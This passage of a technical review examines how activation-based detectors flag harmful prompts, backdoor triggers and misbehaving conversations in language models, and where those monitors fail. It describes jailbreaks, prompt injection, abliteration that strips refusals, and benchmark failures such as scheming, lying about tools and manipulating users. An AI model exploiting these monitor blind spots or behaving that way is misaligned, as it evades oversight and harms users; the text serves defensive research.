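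Functional attribution also takes much more compute than reading activations, because it needs gradient calculations and many extra passes through altered copies of the model. It needs a trusted set too, although performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of that set contained the trigger. Keenan and colleagues propose running a faster activation-based detector with a low threshold first, then passing whatever it flags to functional attribution. This would reduce false alarms, but it would not catch triggered prompts that the first detector missed.

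## Harmful prompts as a rare group in unlabelled traffic

Like a poisoned training set, a day's traffic to a chatbot consists of thousands of unlabelled examples, a few of which are probably harmful. If the harmful prompts shift the model's activations in a shared direction, a method that detects poisoned training images should also detect these prompts. Since 2024, research teams with some shared members have tested this approach on false answers, harmful training data and user prompts.

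Spectral methods had two advantages against backdoors that they lack on unlabelled traffic. First, the poisoned images all shared a trigger, and training amplified its effect. A request for malware and a request for a forged prescription have little in common unless the model represents both as harmful. Second, Tran and colleagues searched one label at a time, which removed much of the ordinary variation between images before they computed an eigenvector. Prompts have no such labels, so every topic, language and format goes into the same covariance matrix.

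### From false answers to harmful training data

The first target was hallucinations, answers that sound informative but are untrue. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) had language models answer questions and recorded the last-token activation for each question and answer together. It scored each answer by projecting its activation onto the top singular vectors, provisionally labelled the high scorers false and the rest true, and trained a small neural network on those labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the network reached an AUROC of 0.786 with Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.810 for a classifier trained on correct labels. The projection score alone gave worse results than the network on all four sets of questions.

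Du and colleagues did not control ε, which was the share of answers the model got wrong. Their result suggests that the directions in which a model's activations vary most can carry information about truth, but it is weak evidence about rare groups.

In *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Choi, Du and Li (2024) used a similar score to clean training data. They built sets of 3,000 question-and-answer pairs, of which 10% to 30% were harmful, deleted the highest-scoring pairs and fine-tuned a model on the rest. At ε = 25%, this lowered Llama-2-7B's share of harmful responses from 39.9% to 28.8%. Deleting the same number of pairs at random lowered it only to 37.9%.

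The detection itself was much less impressive. At ε = 30%, the top singular vector gave an AUROC of 0.687, and adding more vectors lowered this to 0.579 with 16. The top vector flagged 59% of the harmful pairs, along with about 450 pairs labelled benign. Even so, the model trained on filtered data gave slightly fewer harmful responses than a model trained with every harmful pair removed (29.6% against 32.0%). Choi and colleagues infer that some pairs labelled benign also weaken a model's safety and that their filter catches these. If so, the model's safety after filtering is a poor measure of how well the filter finds harmful examples.

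### How VLMGuard works

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *VLMGuard*, applied the same approach to prompts for vision-language models, which take an image together with text. The 2026 version of the work tests mixtures in which only one prompt in 200, or one in 1,000, is harmful. The method has six steps:

1. Run N unlabelled prompts through the model and record each one's last-token activation at a chosen layer.
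2. Subtract the mean μ and compute the top k singular vectors v₁ to v_k, with singular values s₁ to s_k.
3. Give each activation x the score κ(x) = (1/k) Σⱼ sⱼ ⟨x − μ, vⱼ⟩².
4. Put the prompts that score above a threshold T in a provisional harmful set and the rest in a provisional benign set.
5. Train a small three-layer neural network to predict from the activation which set a prompt is in. The training loss gives the two sets equal weight, however small the harmful one is.
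6. Score new prompts with the network.

The last two steps remove a practical limitation of mixed-set methods, because the defender needs a batch only for training. The trained network can then classify each prompt before the model answers it, which adds about a quarter of a millisecond per prompt.

The weights sⱼ make the score strongly favour directions in which the prompts vary widely. Each singular value is proportional to the standard deviation along its vector. If a prompt lies two standard deviations out, its squared projection is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so its contribution to the score grows with the cube of the standard deviation. A direction with ten times the standard deviation of another therefore counts a thousand times as much. This is close to the opposite of whitening, and it can work only if harm shows up in directions where the prompts vary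 a great deal.

### Results with a handful of harmful prompts

Fang and colleagues built three tests from public benchmarks. The first combines jailbreaks from JailBreakV-28K with benign image-captioning prompts from a different source. The other two take benign prompts from VLGuard and harmful prompts from both VLGuard and either MLLMGuard or MSSBench. At ε = 0.005, the two smaller tests contain only four and six harmful prompts.

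| Test | Benign prompts in the mixture | Harmful prompts in the mixture | VLMGuard on Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VLMGuard on LLaVA-1.6-7B | GPT-5.4 as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailBreakV and GPT4V | 16,023 | 80 | 0.981 | 0.966 | 0.942 |
| VLGuard and MLLMGuard | 977 | 4 | 0.944 | 0.919 | 0.864 |
| VLGuard and MSSBench | 1,275 | 6 | 0.920 | 0.905 | 0.876 |

*AUROC on separate test prompts, at ε = 0.005. GPT-5.4 received each prompt with a request to estimate the probability of harm.*

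At ε = 0.001, the mixture for the third test contained a single harmful prompt, and the AUROC on Qwen was still 0.882. On the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the AUROC was 0.975 at ε = 0.005.

In the second test, the detector on Qwen caught 74.5% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%. If one prompt in 200 were harmful, 27% of the prompts it flagged would be harmful. Fang and colleagues also report that it caught 33% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but the test had only 558 benign prompts, and 0.1% of these is less than one prompt.

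The network is essential to the method, since thresholding the projection score without it gave a lower AUROC on all three tests. This is surprising at first, because the network is trained only on labels from the score, and most of the "harmful" labels are wrong. In the third test, the score flagged 20 of the 1,281 prompts in the mixture, including five of the six harmful ones and 15 benign ones.

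The network can do well even when the labels are far worse than that. When Fang and colleagues set the threshold at the 60th percentile, the provisional harmful set contained about 512 prompts, of which at most six were harmful. At least 98.8% of its labels were wrong, yet the network still had an AUROC above 0.9. Six examples among 512 are hardly enough to learn what harmful prompts look like, so the network probably learned to tell high-scoring benign prompts from low-scoring ones, with harmful prompts lying even further in the same direction.

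### A bound on averages

Fang and colleagues support the score with a proposition about the Huber mixture. Its main form states that the average score of harmful prompts exceeds that of benign prompts by roughly (1 − ε)‖Δ‖² − C, where C is a constant. The appendix proves a more precise version for the score without the weights sⱼ:

E[κ | harmful] − E[κ | benign] ≥ (1 − 2ε)·αₖ‖Δ‖² − 2kσ²

Here σ² is the largest variance that either group has in any direction, and αₖ is the share of the gap's squared length within the top k directions. The proof splits each group's average score into the group's variance in those directions and the squared distance of its centre from the overall mean. The variances differ between the groups by no more than the last term. The squared distances are proportional to (1 − ε)² for the harmful group and ε² for the benign one, and subtracting these gives the factor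 1 − 2ε.

A difference in average scores doesn't imply that individual prompts separate. Suppose k is 1, the top direction coincides with the gap, both groups are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 along it, and the gap is 1.5. The right-hand side of the bound is positive (0.23), and harmful prompts score 3.2 on average against 1.0 for benign ones. But the AUROC is only 0.75, and a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate catches 14% of harmful prompts. At ε = 0.005, about 7% of the flagged prompts would be harmful. The spectral separability lemma does limit the errors on individual points, but it requires a much larger gap.

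The bound also depends on αₖ, and a rare group has little power to make αₖ large. The harmful prompts add a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along the gap. If the gap is perpendicular to the main benign direction, whose standard deviation is σ, the harmful group sets the top eigenvector only when this exceeds about σ². At ε = 0.005, that requires

‖Δ‖ > σ / √(ε(1 − ε)) ≈ 14σ

and at ε = 0.001 the gap must exceed about 32σ. The condition in the appendix for the top vector to point mainly along the gap is stricter still, about 20σ at ε = 0.005. For comparison, the planted pictures in the experiments of Tran and colleagues were 4.0 and 5.6 standard deviations away, after training had amplified the trigger. It seems unlikely that harmful prompts lie two or three times further out when nobody has trained the model on a trigger.

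The gap may instead lie along directions in which benign prompts already vary. The span of the top singular vectors then contains the gap even if almost none of the prompts in the mixture are harmful.

### Where the gap lies

Fang and colleagues measured αₖ for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the pattern favours the second explanation.

| Test | Top 3 directions, ε = 0.5% | Top 10 directions, ε = 0.5% | Top 3 directions, ε = 5% | Top 10 directions, ε = 5% |
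|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailBreakV and GPT4V | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| VLGuard and MLLMGuard | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| VLGuard and MSSBench | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

*Share of the squared gap within the top directions of the mixture.*

The gap is strongly aligned with the main variation among prompts, since a random direction in a space of several thousand dimensions would have well under 1% of its squared length in any given ten directions. The gap seems to be spread over several directions in which the benign prompts already varied widely. If the harmful group had created a dominant direction of its own, that direction would contain nearly all of the gap, but at ε = 0.5% even the top three directions contain only 56% to 65% of it.

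At ε = 5%, a perpendicular gap needs to exceed only 4.6σ to set the top eigenvector, and the share in the top three directions rises to about 0.9 in two of the tests. The harmful prompts themselves may be shaping these directions at this point. Some of the rise could also come from noise in the estimate of Δ, which averages over only four or six harmful prompts.

αₖ measures the direction of the gap but not its size relative to the spread of benign prompts. With k = 10 and αₖ = 0.8, the bound is positive only if the gap exceeds about 5σ. The appendix doesn't report the ratio of the gap to σ, so the measurements don't establish that the proposition applies to these models.

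Results at high contamination rates are also hard to reconcile with the theory. At ε = 0.5, the two centres are equally far from the overall mean and the first term of the bound is zero. Above 0.5 the term is negative, because harmful prompts are the majority and benign ones are the outliers. If the mean gap were responsible for the scores, the detector should fail at 0.5 and give benign prompts the higher scores at 0.9. But its AUROC in the third test was 0.949 at ε = 0.5 and 0.958 at ε = 0.9. Fang and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the method doesn't need a precise estimate of ε. The results also suggest that harmful prompts score high for some reason other than rarity. They may simply vary more than benign prompts do in the chosen layer, which the proof allows for but does not rely on.

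### Paraphrased prompts

If harm lies along directions in which benign prompts already vary, some harmless changes to a prompt should raise its score. Fang and colleagues tested this by translating benign VLGuard prompts into another language and back, which changes words and sentence structure but keeps the intent. The paraphrases received systematically higher projection scores than the originals and overlapped much more with harmful prompts. The researchers attribute this to the top singular vectors, which can reflect many things, including phrasing, instruction style, length and templates.

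The network's scores for the paraphrases and the harmful prompts were further apart. Fang and colleagues suggest that the network uses more of the activation than the score does and learns to give such variation less weight. It may also help that scattered errors in the provisional labels are easier to ignore. If the five harmful prompts in a set of 20 share a feature and the 15 benign ones don't, a network will fit that feature first. The comparison only plots score distributions for one model, so it is unclear how many false alarms the network would avoid in practice.

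Back-translation is also a mild change compared with the variation in real traffic, where users write in dialect, paste in logs and contracts, and ask for advice in long personal messages. A score that rises after back-translation would probably be affected by these differences too.

### Data sources and unusual benign prompts

When harmful and benign prompts come from different benchmarks, a detector can do well by recognising the benchmark. The first test is the most exposed to this problem because all its harmful prompts come from one source and all its benign prompts from another. It also has the highest AUROC. As a control, Fang and colleagues ran the method on VLGuard alone, which contains both kinds of prompt. The AUROC was 0.911, compared with 0.841 for ASTRA and 0.688 for HiddenDetect, two earlier detectors that also use activations. Differences between benchmarks therefore can't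 explain most of the result in the tests that use VLGuard.

The control does not show which difference within VLGuard the detector uses. In the published examples, the benign prompts ask the model to describe an image, while the harmful ones ask for medical or financial advice based on it. A detector could separate these by recognising requests for advice, many of which would be harmless in ordinary traffic. MSSBench has 376 benign prompts as well as 376 harmful ones, and including the benign ones would have made the third test harder.

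Detection also depends on the image. The AUROC in the third test fell from 0.920 to 0.797 with Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model. Some of these prompts are harmful only with their image, so 0.797 is not a fair estimate for text prompts in general, but the high figures in the earlier table don't apply to text-only models either.

In another test, Fang and colleagues added 200 exam questions from MMMU, a benchmark of university-level problems with images, to the training mixture and 200 more to the test set. By a standard measure of the difference between distributions, the exam questions were further from the ordinary benign prompts than the harmful prompts were (0.97 against 0.74). The network still gave the exam questions low scores, well separated from those of the harmful prompts.

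This result is good for an operator, because unusual but harmless prompts often cause false alarms, but it is puzzling for a method that looks for outliers. The exam questions made up 13.5% of the mixture and outnumbered the six harmful prompts by more than 30 to one. A group that large and far from the other prompts should dominate the top singular vectors and receive the highest scores. Either the exam questions differ from other benign prompts in ways that barely change their average activation in the chosen layer, or something other than the mixture directs the method towards harm.

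### The part played by 100 labelled prompts

Fang and colleagues used 100 labelled prompts to choose the layer, the number of vectors k and the threshold T. The projects on false answers and training data also used 100 labelled examples to make similar choices. The labelled prompts came from the same benchmarks as the test data but did not overlap with it. Even if only a tenth of them were harmful, they included more harmful prompts than the whole mixture did in either of the smaller tests.

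These choices affect the results considerably. Summing the scores from all layers instead of using the best layer lowered the AUROC in the third test from 0.920 to 0.815. The labelled prompts also make it possible to tell which of the mixture's many wide directions relates to harm, which can't be determined from the mixture alone. A layer whose widest directions reflected image size or prompt length would perform poorly on the labelled prompts, so it wouldn't be selected. This could explain how the method works with one harmful prompt in the mixture, and why it doesn't flag exam questions.

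The unlabelled data can still help, because choosing three settings takes much less information than training a classifier on thousands of activation values. But Llorente-Saguer trained a strong linear probe on 200 labelled prompts, so the obvious comparison is a probe trained directly on these 100, which the published results don't include. They do include Guardrank, a detector trained on the complete labelled sets. On LLaVA, Guardrank did slightly better than VLMGuard in two tests and slightly worse in the third.

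### Testing a whole batch

VLMGuard trains on a batch of prompts but then evaluates each prompt separately. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (2026) instead evaluates a whole batch together, because there is evidence that attackers who keep revising a jailbreak can get past even the strongest detectors that inspect one prompt at a time. It uses a two-sample test, which compares the activations of a collection of incoming prompts with those of an attack-free reference set to check whether both could have come from the same distribution.

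A batch can reveal a group whose members are hard to identify individually. Suppose that harmful prompts are shifted by one standard deviation in a known direction, which gives an AUROC of only 0.76 for single prompts. If they make up ε = 5% of a batch of 10,000, they shift the batch average by 0.05 standard deviations, five times its standard error. At ε = 0.5%, a shift of five standard errors would require a million prompts. If the direction is unknown, the test needs more data because it has to search across directions and allow for differences that arise by chance.

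Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025) make that allowance by calibrating their test, using a general procedure described in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*. They draw many batches from clean data, compare each with the reference set and record how large a difference the test finds. The p-value of a new batch is the share of clean batches that gave a larger difference. If the alarm is set at p < 0.05, about 5% of clean batches trigger it, so an operator who tested a batch every hour would see roughly one false alarm a day.

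Their test searches for differences with a few bell-shaped functions, which move during training towards regions where the new batch has more points than the reference. The functions also move towards chance clusters, which makes real anomalies harder to detect. This doesn't raise the false-alarm rate, because the same thing happens with the clean batches during calibration. In one experiment, Grosso and colleagues hid AI-generated lines among verses of Dante's *Divine Comedy*. The generated lines made up 2% to 20% of each 1,000-line sample, whereas serious misuse would usually be a far smaller share of a chatbot's traffic.

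An operator can raise ε, the share of harmful prompts in a batch, by changing how traffic is grouped. A batch can be the queries of one account, of a group of accounts, or of everyone over a short period. If someone sends only jailbreaks, their prompts might make up 0.1% of all traffic but 100% of a batch drawn from their account. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) applies a similar test to customers who send a model many queries to copy it, and calibrates the test by comparing benign traffic with other benign traffic.

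*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* reports that its test detected a collection of Llama 3 jailbreaks significantly better than standard two-sample tests did. The test also returns the activation features in which the batch differs from the reference, so an analyst knows what to inspect after an alarm. These features divided the jailbreaks into direct requests and "scaffolded" prompts, which presumably wrap the request in a role or template. The two groups lie in nearly perpendicular directions. For a spectral score, this would split an already small ε between them, and the top eigenvector could find at most one group.

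The same two groups also appear in benign prompts. This agrees with the measurements of αₖ for VLMGuard, where harmful prompts differed from benign ones mainly along directions in which benign prompts already varied. Harmless changes in traffic can therefore look like an attack. If a new feature attracted many users who write role-playing prompts, the batch could differ from the reference much as a wave of scaffolded jailbreaks would, and calibrating on last month's traffic would not prevent the false alarm.

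## Harmful prompts as departures from a benign reference

Several recent detectors judge each prompt by its distance from a benign reference set. The argument for this approach has three premises:

1. Benign activations occupy a region that a defender can learn from a manageable number of examples.
2. Harmful prompts fall outside that region.
3. Few benign prompts fall outside it.

Any of these premises can fail while the others hold. If the reference set is in English, a harmless question in Swahili may violate the third. A plainly worded request for help secretly reading a partner's messages may violate the second, because its vocabulary, grammar and length are ordinary.

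### One angle, six small models

LatentBiopsy, the detector that Llorente-Saguer proposes in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, describes the benign region with a single angle. It works as follows:

1. Run 200 benign prompts through the model and compute the first principal component c of their activations at one layer.
2. For each prompt, with activation x, compute the angle θ = arccos(x·c / ‖x‖).
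3. Fit a bell curve with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ to the 200 benign angles.
4. Score a new prompt by how unlikely its angle is under that curve. The score rises with (θ − μ₀)²/σ₀², so unusually small and unusually large angles both count.

Using the angle removes the effect of an activation's length, which tends to grow from layer to layer whatever the prompt means.

The tests covered the base, chat and "abliterated" chat versions of two families of Qwen models. Abliteration edits a chat model's weights to remove the refusal direction, a direction in activation space, so that the model largely stops refusing requests. The benign prompts were ordinary instructions from Alpaca-Cleaned, and the harmful prompts were 520 requests from AdvBench.

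| Model | AUROC | False positives when 90% of harmful prompts are caught | Average benign angle | Average harmful angle | Both angles with c reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, base | 0.964 | 7% | 67° | 104° | |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, chat | 0.950 | 10% | 67° | 103° | |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, abliterated | 0.952 | 10% | 67° | 103° | |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, base | 0.959 | 10% | 104° | 78° | 76° and 102° |
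| Qwen2.5-0.5B, chat | 0.942 | 13% | 101° | 75° | 79° and 105° |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, abliterated | 0.937 | 12% | 109° | 75° | 71° and 105° |

*The false-positive rates follow from the published precision at 90% recall.*

The abliterated models come within 0.005 of the chat models they were made from. Stripping the refusals out of an open model therefore doesn't remove whatever this detector relies on.

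The AUROC makes the detector look more useful than it would be in practice. Harmful prompts lie 2.3 to 2.5 benign standard deviations from the benign mean, and their angles vary by only 2 or 3 degrees. A threshold that flags only the outermost 1% of benign prompts therefore misses most harmful ones. If benign angles followed the fitted bell curve, it would catch between 2% and 25% of harmful prompts, depending on the model. Catching 90% of them means flagging 7% to 13% of benign prompts. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, only about 1% of the flagged prompts would be harmful.

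Using two to four principal components instead of one lowered the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06. In two of the six models, the angle to the average benign activation worked slightly better than the angle to c, so the first principal component may have no special connection with harm.

### What the data sets have in common with harm

LatentBiopsy also separated the AdvBench requests perfectly from 250 XSTest prompts, which are harmless questions that contain alarming words (AUROC 1.000 in all six models). This separation may not reflect intent, because the data sets also differ in form. AdvBench consists of commands, normally written without a full stop. Most Alpaca instructions end in a full stop or a question mark, and XSTest consists almost entirely of questions. Without a chat template, the last token would therefore usually be a word in AdvBench and a punctuation mark in the other two.

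Two details fit this explanation. In the Qwen3.5 models, the separation from XSTest was perfect at every layer, including the earliest ones, which come before much of the processing that could identify a request's purpose. It was also perfect with the smallest reference sets, of 10 or 20 benign prompts. Llorente-Saguer considers a shared sentence template the simplest explanation for the narrow range of harmful angles, and names a test on more varied harmful prompts as the main missing experiment. Using harmful test prompts to choose the layer matters little compared with the template problem.

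Harmful prompts can fall within a narrow range of angles without forming a tight cluster. In 1,024 dimensions, the angle between a random vector and a fixed direction has a standard deviation of about 1/√1024 radians, or 1.8 degrees. The harmful angles in the Qwen3.5 models have a standard deviation of 1.7 to 1.9 degrees. Real activations are not random, but they can also differ widely in the other 1,023 dimensions and still make nearly the same angle with one direction. The harmful prompts seem to be spread out in this way. When Llorente-Saguer fitted the detector to harmful prompts instead of benign ones, new harmful prompts looked more unusual than benign prompts did, so the score worked only when reversed.

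### Why the two families look like opposites

Harmful prompts make a larger angle with c than benign prompts do in the Qwen3.5 models, but a smaller one in the Qwen2.5 models. Llorente-Saguer describes this difference as unexplained and gives it as the reason for using a score that treats departures from the benign angle alike in either direction.

The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, however, because benign activations that vary most along c vary equally along −c. The paper doesn't fix the sign, since it requires only that c have length 1. Reversing c changes the sign of x·c, which turns every angle θ into 180° − θ (π − θ in radians). The last column of the table shows the reversed angles for the Qwen2.5 models. With this change, the average angle in all six models is 67° to 79° for benign prompts and 102° to 105° for harmful ones.

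The apparent opposition therefore need not reflect a difference in architecture or training. Software often sets the sign by a rule, such as making the component's largest entry positive. This makes results reproducible, but not comparable between two families whose coordinates mean different things.

Reversing c doesn't affect the AUROC figures, because each prompt's angle stays the same distance from the benign mean. If the defender chooses the sign that puts the benign average below 90°, harmful prompts have larger angles than that average in all six models. A score that flagged only larger angles would avoid the two-sided score's false alarms on benign prompts with unusually small angles. But the tests covered only two related model families, so it is too early to say whether harmful prompts would also have larger angles in other models.

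### Learning the benign region in pieces

Benign traffic includes recipes, legal questions and Python errors, so a single angle or Gaussian distribution describes it crudely. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) divide the benign region into many small pieces and describe them using a small set of features.

The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Its encoder turns an activation a, with perhaps 4,096 numbers, into a list z with 16,384:

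z = ReLU(W_E a + b_E)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activation as â = W_D z + b_D. Training adjusts the matrices W and the vectors b to minimise the average of

‖a − â‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises active features with strength λ. In some of these models, about 100 of the 16,384 features are active for a typical input. Ideally, each feature stands for a recognisable concept.

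Local sparsity is the claim that similar inputs mostly share their active features, so that all the features active anywhere in a neighbourhood make up a small fraction of the 16,384. This is stronger than saying that each input uses few features, because two inputs could use entirely different sets of 100. Chen and colleagues tested a related property by counting the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance. Across all the safe data, they needed 72 components for LLaMA3-8B and 43 for Qwen3-8B. Within a typical cluster of similar inputs, using the features most common in that cluster, they needed 22 for LLaMA3-8B and 20 for Qwen3-8B.

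The simpler of their two detectors, FreqMask-KM, works as follows:

1. Convert the activations of the safe examples into sparse features.
2. Split the examples into clusters with k-means, and record each cluster's centre μ_c.
3. Count how often each feature is active across all the safe examples, and keep only the k most common ones.
4. For a new input with features z, find the nearest centre and add up the differences |zⱼ − μ_cⱼ| over the k features kept.
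5. Flag the input if the total exceeds a threshold.

The second detector, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns which features to select for each cluster and slightly adjusts the autoencoder for that cluster. It then scores an input by how badly the adjusted autoencoder reconstructs the input's activation.

### How many safe examples are enough

A theorem by Chen and colleagues addresses the first premise. It compares FreqMask-KM, fitted to n safe examples, with the version that unlimited safe data would produce, using the same threshold for both. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two disagree on no more than a share η + L·r of new safe inputs, where

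r = ρ + √(2s/(nπ)) · (v + B√(2 log(4K/δ)))

Here K is the number of clusters, π is the share of the data in the smallest one, and s is the largest number of kept features that vary within any cluster. The constant v bounds the typical distance of a point from its cluster's centre, B bounds the greatest distance, and L measures how densely safe scores are concentrated near the threshold. The remaining terms account for mistakes by k-means, where ρ is the resulting error in the centres and η is the share of new safe inputs assigned to the wrong cluster.

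The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and depends on s, not on the autoencoder's 16,384 features. This is a large improvement on robust covariance estimation, where the necessary sample grows with the square of the dimension. The total number of features, d₂, enters only through a condition on the sample size:

n ≥ 8 log(4d₂/δ) / γ²

where γ is the difference in frequency between the rarest feature kept and the most common one dropped. Doubling d₂ barely changes this requirement, but a small γ makes it very demanding. With δ = 0.05, the roughly 206,000 safe examples that Chen and colleagues collected for each model satisfy it only if γ is at least 0.023. If the detector keeps 200 features, neighbours in the frequency ranking differ by about 0.005 on average at most, and a γ of that size would require 4.5 million examples. The theorem also takes the autoencoder as given and puts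 no limit on ρ or η.

Even a perfect description of safe inputs would not establish the second premise. Chen and colleagues state that whether the safe geometry separates safe from unsafe inputs also depends on the unsafe inputs, and does not follow from local sparsity.

### The gap between unsupervised detectors and supervised probes

They therefore tested the detectors on three kinds of unsafe data: harmful requests from BeaverTails, hateful language from ToxiGen, and adversarial attacks from HarmBench. The detectors read the last token of the model's response, not of the prompt, so they may react to a refusal as well as to the request that caused it, and they can act only after the model has answered.

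| Model | FreqMask-KM | LearnedMask-LoRA | Mahalanobis distance | Gaussian mixture | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 (67.5%) | 0.896 (68.5%) | 0.892 (45.8%) | 0.881 (66.4%) | 0.993 (96.4%) |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.937 (45.7%) | 0.912 (45.0%) | 0.913 (40.9%) | 0.906 (38.1%) | 0.972 (90.5%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 (42.9%) | 0.917 (58.1%) | 0.914 (45.8%) | 0.942 (63.9%) | 0.993 (95.7%) |
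| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 (53.5%) | 0.919 (71.9%) | 0.843 (42.1%) | 0.925 (72.5%) | 0.990 (94.8%) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 (26.4%) | 0.904 (64.2%) | 0.901 (64.1%) | 0.861 (62.4%) | 0.983 (94.2%) |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.762 (28.7%) | 0.794 (35.9%) | 0.756 (26.4%) | 0.780 (34.3%) | 0.982 (87.6%) |

*AUROC, with the share of unsafe inputs caught at a 5% false-positive rate in brackets.*

On the five larger models, the best unsupervised detector trails the probe by 0.04 to 0.08 in AUROC. Chen and colleagues consider this gap acceptable because the detector doesn't need unsafe examples. But at a 5% false-positive rate, the probe misses 4% to 10% of unsafe inputs on these models, while the best unsupervised detector for each model misses 27% to 54%, five to nine times as many.

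Chen and colleagues attribute the poor unsupervised results on Qwen 1.5B, the smallest model, to the quality of its representations. But a linear probe reached 0.982 on the same model, so the activations contain the information. The difficulty is that safe data alone don't show which direction separates harmful prompts from safe ones.

The evidence that local sparsity explains the results is mixed. Averaged over the five larger models, FreqMask-KM has an AUROC of 0.904 and LearnedMask-LoRA 0.909, compared with 0.903 for a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the raw activations and 0.893 for Mahalanobis distance. FreqMask-KM also uses the same features in every cluster. A more strictly local version, which kept each cluster's own most common features, reached only 0.790. Removing feature selection lowered AUROC by 0.12 on GPT-oss and 0.09 on Gemma, but by no more than 0.01 on the other three models.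 Johnston and colleagues had also found that counting unfamiliar sparse features gave almost the same results as Mahalanobis distance. Dividing up the benign region seems to help on some models, but other reasonable descriptions of the region do about as well.

The comparison favours the probe in that its training data covered the same kinds of harm as the test. The main reason to use a benign reference is to catch kinds of harm that nobody has labelled.

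### Harmful requests in ordinary words

Many tests of the second premise use jailbreaks, which often contain unusual text, such as strings of random-looking characters or long instructions to play a character. A detector could catch these without responding to harm. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) included the harmful requests without jailbreaks as a control.

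Their detector uses the change in activation from each layer to the next, hₗ₊₁ − hₗ, at the last token of the prompt. It scores how unusual each change is compared with 200 clean examples, then combines the scores from all the layers using Mahalanobis distance. Because 200 examples are far too few to estimate a full covariance matrix of the activations, the detector estimates only the variance of each coordinate. It does estimate a full covariance matrix, with shrinkage, for the layer scores, of which there are 28 to 48.

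The detector flagged 92% to 100% of DAN jailbreaks on four models, and 65.5% to 99% of prompts with machine-optimised suffixes. Plain harmful requests were much harder to detect on some models. It flagged 92% of them on Qwen2.5-14B but only 27% on Llama-3-8B. The threshold was set for a 10% false positive rate, but the average rates in separate experiments with backdoored models were 12.5% to 15.7%. So on Llama-3-8B, a plain harmful request was perhaps two or three times as likely to be flagged as an ordinary prompt.

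Min and colleagues conclude that the larger model distinguishes harmful content even without a jailbreak. They may be right, but the short commands could also differ in style from the clean examples. Testing a matched set of short, harmless commands would help settle the question.

A result on prompt injection shows the same weakness. On three of the four models tested, the detector was worse at catching malicious code when the code fit the surrounding task. It caught every case on all four models when an attacker hid the code in an email. When the task was a question about code, it caught 43% on Llama-3-8B, 88% on Qwen2.5-7B, 91% on Gemma-2-9B and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B.

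*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests the case that matters most for this approach, harm of a kind missing from the training data. Its benchmark, MOOD, has a deliberately narrow training set and seven kinds of failure excluded from it. The benchmark uses whole conversations because several of the failures are in the model's reply rather than the user's prompt. The researchers trained a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations safe or unsafe, and added Mahalanobis distance computed on its activations.

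| Failure | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |

*Share caught with Gemma 2 9B, at a false-positive rate of 1% on familiar safe conversations.*

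The guard model does much worse on most unfamiliar failures than on familiar ones, which supports the case against relying on labels alone. Adding the distance helps in every row. Feng and colleagues report that it raises the average from 38.8% to 44.8%, but that average includes the familiar conversations. Over the seven unfamiliar failures, the average rises from 31% to 38%. A 1.5-billion-parameter guard model combined with detectors of unfamiliar inputs matched or beat a guard model about 20 times larger, so the gain doesn't require a large guard model.

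The gain was largest for jailbreaks and tiny for insecure code, even though the training conversations looked nothing like programming help. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's activations can lose distinctions that don't matter for its training task. Representing whether a program is secure would do little to help a classifier trained to separate polite refusals from harmful advice. A kind of harm the defender hasn't seen before can therefore still fall inside the benign region if the activations don't represent what is new about it.

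### Benign prompts far from the reference

The third premise fails badly when the language changes. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with Mahalanobis distance it flagged 98.4%. If 1% of a service's benign traffic were in Swahili, this would raise the overall false-positive rate from 1% to almost 2%. The same detector had caught 1.8% of the insecure code, so it was far more sensitive to an unfamiliar language than to an unfamiliar kind of harm.

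Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set lowered the false-positive rate on Swahili to 7.6%, without lowering the average share of failures caught. The added examples increase the reference set's variance in the direction that Swahili shifts the activations. Mahalanobis distance divides by that variance, so Swahili inputs get lower scores. The fix is easy once someone has noticed the problem, but an operator would have to repeat it for other missing languages, formats and specialist subjects, and would first have to check by hand that the unfamiliar traffic was harmless.

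New subjects in the same language can be just as troublesome. Chen and colleagues added two benign data sets that their detector had not trained on: HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likely continuation of everyday scenes, and a collection of ordinary requests to an assistant. The AUROC of FreqMask-KM fell to between 0.265 and 0.750 across the six models. On three of them it was below 0.5, so a random benign input tended to score higher than a random unsafe one. Neither a better threshold nor reversing the score can fix this, because reversal would make familiar safe inputs look the most suspicious.

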